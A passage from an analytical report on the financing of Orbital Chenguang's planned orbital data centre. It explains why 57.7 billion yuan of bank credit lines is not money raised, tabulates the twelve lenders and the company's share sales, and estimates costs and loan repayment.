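The 57.7 billion yuan ($8.4 billion) is the most that a group of banks have said they might lend Orbital Chenguang, and there is no sign that the company has borrowed any of it. The company has raised about half a billion yuan ($72 million) by selling shares. The full loan would pay for perhaps 4% to 10% of a gigawatt on most current cost estimates, and it is hard to see what income would repay it.

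### How a credit line differs from money

A company never has to repay cash it raises by selling shares, because the buyers get part of the company in return, but it must repay a loan with interest. A credit line only sets the maximum a bank may lend. A letter of intent is a weaker commitment, because the bank is expressing willingness to lend before it has approved anything.

Shanghai Securities News doesn't say how much of Orbital Chenguang's total came from strategic credit agreements (战略授信协议) and how much from letters of intent (授信意向函). The amount from each bank isn't public either. An equal split among the twelve named banks would come to 4.8 billion yuan each.

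*基于大数据技术的产业园区普惠融资服务* (China Guangfa Bank Shanghai Branch, 2024) describes an online lending service in which a company applies for credit, is approved, signs a contract, draws down the loan and repays it. The company receives no money until it draws down the loan.

Shunhao, Orbital Chenguang's largest outside shareholder, has used ordinary credit lines. In 2022 its board decided to apply for 410 million yuan of credit from two banks, including Huaxia Bank, which is also on Orbital Chenguang's list. According to *关于公司向银行申请综合授信额度的公告* (2022), Shunhao would not have to provide collateral and could borrow, repay and borrow again, but the amount, length and type of each loan would depend on contracts it signed later. The lines also covered bank bills, which are promises to pay a supplier later, so a company can use part of a credit line without receiving cash.

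A loan can be far smaller than the ceiling on a credit line. Shenzhen Qiangrui Precision Technology's *Progress Announcement on the Company's Application for Comprehensive Credit Line* (2026) reports a ceiling of 200 million yuan for the year and a one-year loan of 10 million yuan from the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China.

"Raised", "financed" and "committed" are therefore the wrong words for the 57.7 billion yuan. A company has raised money when it has sold shares or drawn a loan. China in Space used "Financed" in its headline, although its article correctly describes credit lines. Semafor's "commitments" would be right if the banks had to lend once the company met agreed conditions. Banks sell such promises, usually for a yearly fee on the unused amount, but none of the reports mentions that kind of agreement here.

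Under the agreement in Shunhao's April filing, the investors who bought shares in spring 2026 committed to pay in full within ten working days of receiving a payment notice, once certain conditions were met.

### The twelve banks

China in Space names all twelve. The Chinese government or a company it owns is an important shareholder in nearly all of them, but Chinese regulators class only three as large state-owned commercial banks.

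| Banks | Ownership |
|---|---|
| Bank of China, Agricultural Bank of China, Bank of Communications | Large state-owned banks; the central government is the main shareholder |
| CITIC Bank, China Everbright Bank | Financial groups owned by the central government control them |
| China Merchants Bank | No controlling owner; a central state-owned group is the largest shareholder |
| Shanghai Pudong Development Bank, Industrial Bank, Huaxia Bank, Bank of Hangzhou | No controlling owner; local state bodies or companies are the largest shareholders |
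| Bank of Beijing | No controlling owner; the Dutch bank ING has the largest single stake, but city-owned companies together hold more |
| China Minsheng Bank | No controlling owner; private companies founded most of it |

Semafor describes the lenders as state-owned or state-linked, which is fair for every bank except Minsheng. State ownership makes it easier for the government to encourage lending to a favored project, but these are commercial banks with their own shareholders and loan officers. The list doesn't include China Development Bank, the state policy bank that specializes in long-term infrastructure loans and would be a natural lender for a project that runs to 2035.

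The $8.4 billion is unusually large for a company as small as Orbital Chenguang. It is 76 times the one-year credit ceiling of 755 million yuan in Aerospace Intelligent Manufacturing's *Announcement on Applying for Comprehensive Credit from Financial Institutions* (2026), and that company is already publicly listed.

Young companies have a reason to publicize such figures. In June 2025 the electric truck maker Windrose announced more than 1.5 billion yuan of credit lines from five banks. Monika (2025) calls this an "endorsement" in *Windrose Technology so far secures over 1.5 billion yuan in credit lines*. A bank risks little by signing a framework agreement, and may win deposits and other business if the company grows.

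### What a bank wants to know before it lends

CITIC Bank's Beijing branch judges young technology companies by their patents, research spending, managers and investors as well as ordinary credit records, according to its *基于大数据技术的科技成果转化贷款服务* (2025). It tries to estimate both growth and the ability to repay. Orbital Chenguang would do badly on ability to repay but well on some of the other criteria, because it has well-known investors, a place in a city plan and, since July, a satellite in orbit.

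For a large project, a bank normally also wants a budget, permits, a guarantee or collateral, and evidence that the owners are risking their own money. Chinese rules generally require investors to put up at least 20% of the cost of a large industrial project. If a bank applied that share to satellites, the company would need 14.4 billion yuan from shareholders to borrow 57.7 billion. The half a billion yuan the company has raised would support about 2 billion in loans.

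Satellites are poor collateral. A bank can't bring one back from orbit and sell it as it could an office building, and few buyers would want a single satellite from someone else's data center. The chips also lose value every month, even if everything works. Insurance could cover a failed launch, but probably not losses from a lack of customers.

### The shares the company has sold

Orbital Chenguang's share sales are much better documented than its credit lines. The value in the last column is the price investors paid divided by the share of the company they received. The May and June amounts are estimates.

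| Round | Investors (million yuan) | Total (million yuan) | Implied value of the company afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Shunhao (110), Lenovo venture fund (20), the team (10) | 140 | 570 million yuan |
| Early 2026 | Shunhao (75), a partnership linked to it (20) | 95 | 665 million yuan |
| Spring 2026 | Outside investors (145), another partnership linked to Shunhao (25) | 170 | 1.17 billion yuan |
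| May 2026 | Four Beijing funds | About 30 | 1.2 billion yuan |
| June 2026 | Baidu's venture fund and six others | About 60 | 1.26 billion yuan |

uSMART's *順灝股份領投1.1億!北京軌道辰光開闢太空數據中心新賽道* (2025) gives the breakdown for June 2025. It makes it almost certain that the 140 million yuan reported as funding for the institute was this share sale, in which the city bought no shares. The 570 million valuation is calculated from Shunhao's 19.30% stake, which Zhitong Finance (智通財經, 2025) also reports.

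In early 2026, Shanghai Shunhao and the linked partnership bought more shares at almost exactly the June price, according to calculations from its filing and the later shareholder list. By then the institute and the city had presented the gigawatt plan. A few months later, outside investors paid 50% more per share, although the company hadn't launched anything in the meantime. Shunhao may have had a right to buy at the old price, or the outside investors may have been more optimistic.

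The spring round is almost certainly the one the company announced on April 20 without giving an amount. Its named investors were Haisong Capital, Cathay Capital, China Securities Investment (中信建投投资), Inno Angel Fund, Anhui Xinhua Group, Zhike Industrial Investment, Kunlun Capital and Lizhe Fund. They and the linked partnership agreed to pay 170 million yuan, or about $25 million, and the credit figure announced the same day was 340 times that amount.

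Shunhao's stake fell from 27.8% to 23.8% because it chose not to buy any of the new shares. Keeping its percentage would have cost about 47 million yuan. Despite the dilution, the higher share price raised the paper value of its holding from about 185 million yuan to 278 million.

For the two later rounds, the only available figures are the changes in registered capital, from JRJ and Shunhao's list. At the spring price, the increase before the June round would have cost almost exactly 30 million yuan, a round number that suggests the four Beijing funds paid that price. The June increase would have cost 60 million yuan at the same price, or 100 million if the June investors valued the company at 2 billion yuan before investing.

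Besides Baidu's fund, the June investors were Gongrong Shunxi, Jianxin Beijing, Guoke Investment, Addor Capital, Huaqiang Capital and Feitu Ventures. Judging by their names, Gongrong Shunxi is connected to ICBC and Jianxin Beijing to China Construction Bank, neither of which is among the twelve banks. If so, two of China's three largest banks have money at risk in Orbital Chenguang through small shareholdings.

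The company raised about 260 million yuan ($38 million) in three rounds over three months. Shanghai Securities News calls both the pace and the size rare in the industry. The pace is fast, but the sum is ordinary for a company that wants to build satellites.

### Shunhao's finances and its warnings

Shunhao has invested 185 million yuan in Orbital Chenguang and can't afford to invest much more. In the first three quarters of 2026, its revenue fell 11% to 800 million yuan and it lost 5.6 million, according to Zhang Yiming (张益铭, 2026), in *控股股东两日减持398万股，套现3562万元！* It lost 37 million in the third quarter, which wiped out its profit from the first half. Its total assets are 2.76 billion yuan, less than 5% of the credit lines, so it could guarantee only a small part of them.

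Shunhao's share price has followed the excitement about space computing much more closely than it has followed the company's packaging business. The price rose sixfold in 2025, peaked at 23.40 yuan on January 12, 2026, fell to 6.98 in late October and closed at 11.29 on November 10. At that closing price, the company was worth about 12 billion yuan. Its stake in Orbital Chenguang, at the price investors paid in the spring, was worth about 2% of that.

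Shunhao's controlling shareholder sold nearly 3% of Shunhao between October 29 and November 10, citing its own need for funds. After the sales, it and a person acting with it still held 20.91%, as Shunhao disclosed in *关于控股股东及其一致行动人权益变动触及1%整数倍的公告* (2026). The owner best placed to give Shunhao more money was therefore reducing its investment, though the sales don't change Shunhao's stake in Orbital Chenguang and may have nothing to do with the data center plan.

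After Chenguang-1 opened to outside users and American regulators approved SpaceX's constellation, Shunhao's shares jumped again, and the exchange's rules required the company to issue a notice, dated December 1. Shunhao told investors that Orbital Chenguang is still a startup and has not made a profit. The notice listed four unsolved problems for data centers in orbit: reliable components, the limits of cooling, power supply and communication bandwidth. It also cited radiation, the difficulty of repairs, debris, and regulation of data and space traffic. Shunhao warned that commercial use could take a long time and that earnings could come later and be lower than expected.

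Companies write such notices partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the list of risks isn't evidence that any has happened. The statement about profit is more informative. Shunhao gave no figure for Orbital Chenguang's revenue or losses, but said that its new service on Chenguang-1 depends on orders and test performance and won't directly affect Shunhao in the short term.

### What the company has said about spending

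Orbital Chenguang has not published a breakdown of how it would spend the 57.7 billion yuan. China in Space describes the purpose of the April share sale only as developing critical technologies and setting up services. The investment agreement allows spending on expansion, research, production, equipment and the company's main business. The company needs the new investors' consent to invest the money in other companies, lend it or trade securities with it.

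The agreement also bars the company from using the money to repay its own or its shareholders' debts unless every shareholder agrees. A bank therefore can't count on being repaid from the 170 million yuan raised in the spring round.

Neither the reports on the May and June share sales nor Shunhao's December notice mention a loan drawn from the credit lines. A private company doesn't have to announce every loan, so Orbital Chenguang could have borrowed a few million yuan for wages or parts without anyone outside noticing. A loan of several billion yuan would be hard to miss because it would show up in satellite orders, launch contracts or a factory.

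### A rough budget

The first stage of the plan would use only a small part of the credit lines. The estimate below covers more test satellites and the 200-kilowatt constellation due by the end of 2027. All the prices are guesses, and none comes from the company.

| Item | Assumptions | Cost (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Two or three more test satellites | 100 million yuan each, including launch and testing | 0.2–0.3 |
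| 33 to 40 satellites like Chenguang-1 | 20–40 million yuan each | 0.7–1.6 |
| Launching the constellation | 13–16 tonnes at 50,000–70,000 yuan per kg | 0.7–1.1 |
| A satellite factory | Modest size, built in steps | 1.0–3.0 |
| Relay satellites and ground stations | A first, partial network | 0.5–1.0 |
| Total | | 3.1–7.0 |

This is 5% to 12% of the credit lines but six to fourteen times what the company has raised from shareholders. The company could avoid most of the factory's cost by continuing to buy satellites from Spacety, which built Chenguang-1. Even then, it would need a much larger share sale or actual loans to fund the first constellation.

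The table shows how much power capacity $8.4 billion would buy if the company spent all of it on satellites, launches and computing hardware. In each of the first three rows, the computing hardware alone costs $30 billion per gigawatt, so the money would not buy a full gigawatt.

| Cost assumption | Cost per GW | What $8.4 billion buys |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and launches at $50 billion per GW | $80 billion | 105 MW |
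| Satellites and launches at $100 billion per GW | $130 billion | 65 MW |
| Zhuque-3's target launch price, 50 kg per kW, satellites at $22 per watt | $197 billion | 43 MW |
| Forethought's median scenario, with cheap Starship launches | $35 billion | 240 MW |

The third row is probably the most relevant to Orbital Chenguang because it uses a Chinese rocket's price, though LandSpace hasn't reached that price yet and it remains a goal. The last row shows how much the answer depends on launch costs, but Orbital Chenguang can't buy launches on Starship.

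Going by the first three rows, the credit lines are about the right size for the plan's second stage. The 2030 constellation would need roughly 20 to 80 megawatts, depending on how efficient its chips are. So $8.4 billion isn't an unreasonable estimate of what the company might want to borrow by 2030, but it would leave the gigawatt center almost entirely unfunded.

### Who would repay the loans

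Orbital Chenguang, or a subsidiary it set up to borrow the money, would be legally responsible for repaying the loans. If the borrower failed, its shareholders would lose their investment, but limited liability means they would owe the banks nothing more unless they had signed a guarantee. China's Civil Code bars government bodies from guaranteeing ordinary company debts, so the city couldn't guarantee the loans itself. It could buy computing from the company, invest more through its funds, or arrange a guarantee from a state-owned company.

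If the company borrowed all 57.7 billion yuan at 3.5% interest and repaid it in equal yearly amounts over five years, it would owe about 12.8 billion yuan ($1.9 billion) a year. Five years is the satellite lifetime used in the cost comparison above. The first year's payment would include 2 billion yuan in interest. By comparison, GuoXing Aerospace, an older company that already has computing satellites in orbit, had total revenue of 703 million yuan in 2025.

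The company would have to charge about $3 to $7 per card-hour to make those payments if the money bought 43 to 105 megawatts, each card used one kilowatt, and customers kept the cards busy 70% of the time. That price doesn't cover staff, ground stations or profit. Nishball and colleagues put the full cost of a much more powerful card on the ground, the Nvidia B300, at $2.37 per hour.

Covering the cost of the first constellation by renting out computing time would be even harder. A loan of 1.5 billion yuan on the same terms would cost about 330 million yuan a year. With eight cards on each satellite, the constellation would have only 264 to 320 cards, and each would have to earn roughly $17 to $21 an hour around the clock. Nobody would pay that to run a chatbot, but a customer might pay it for early warning of floods or for faster military or weather images. The price would then depend on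 the information rather than the computing.

That makes public agencies the most plausible customers for the first stage. If a ministry or the city signed a five-year contract to buy processed satellite data, a bank could lend a few hundred million yuan against it well before computing in orbit was competitive. Chenguang-1's test service is too small to support such a loan, and the reports on its opening include no price or paid order.

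The company could also repay early loans by selling more shares, perhaps through a stock market listing. Chinese investors' enthusiasm for Shunhao suggests that a listing could raise a lot of money. But new shareholders would then be paying off the banks before the business had earned anything. Their agreement would also have to allow their money to be used to repay loans, which the spring investors' agreement does not.
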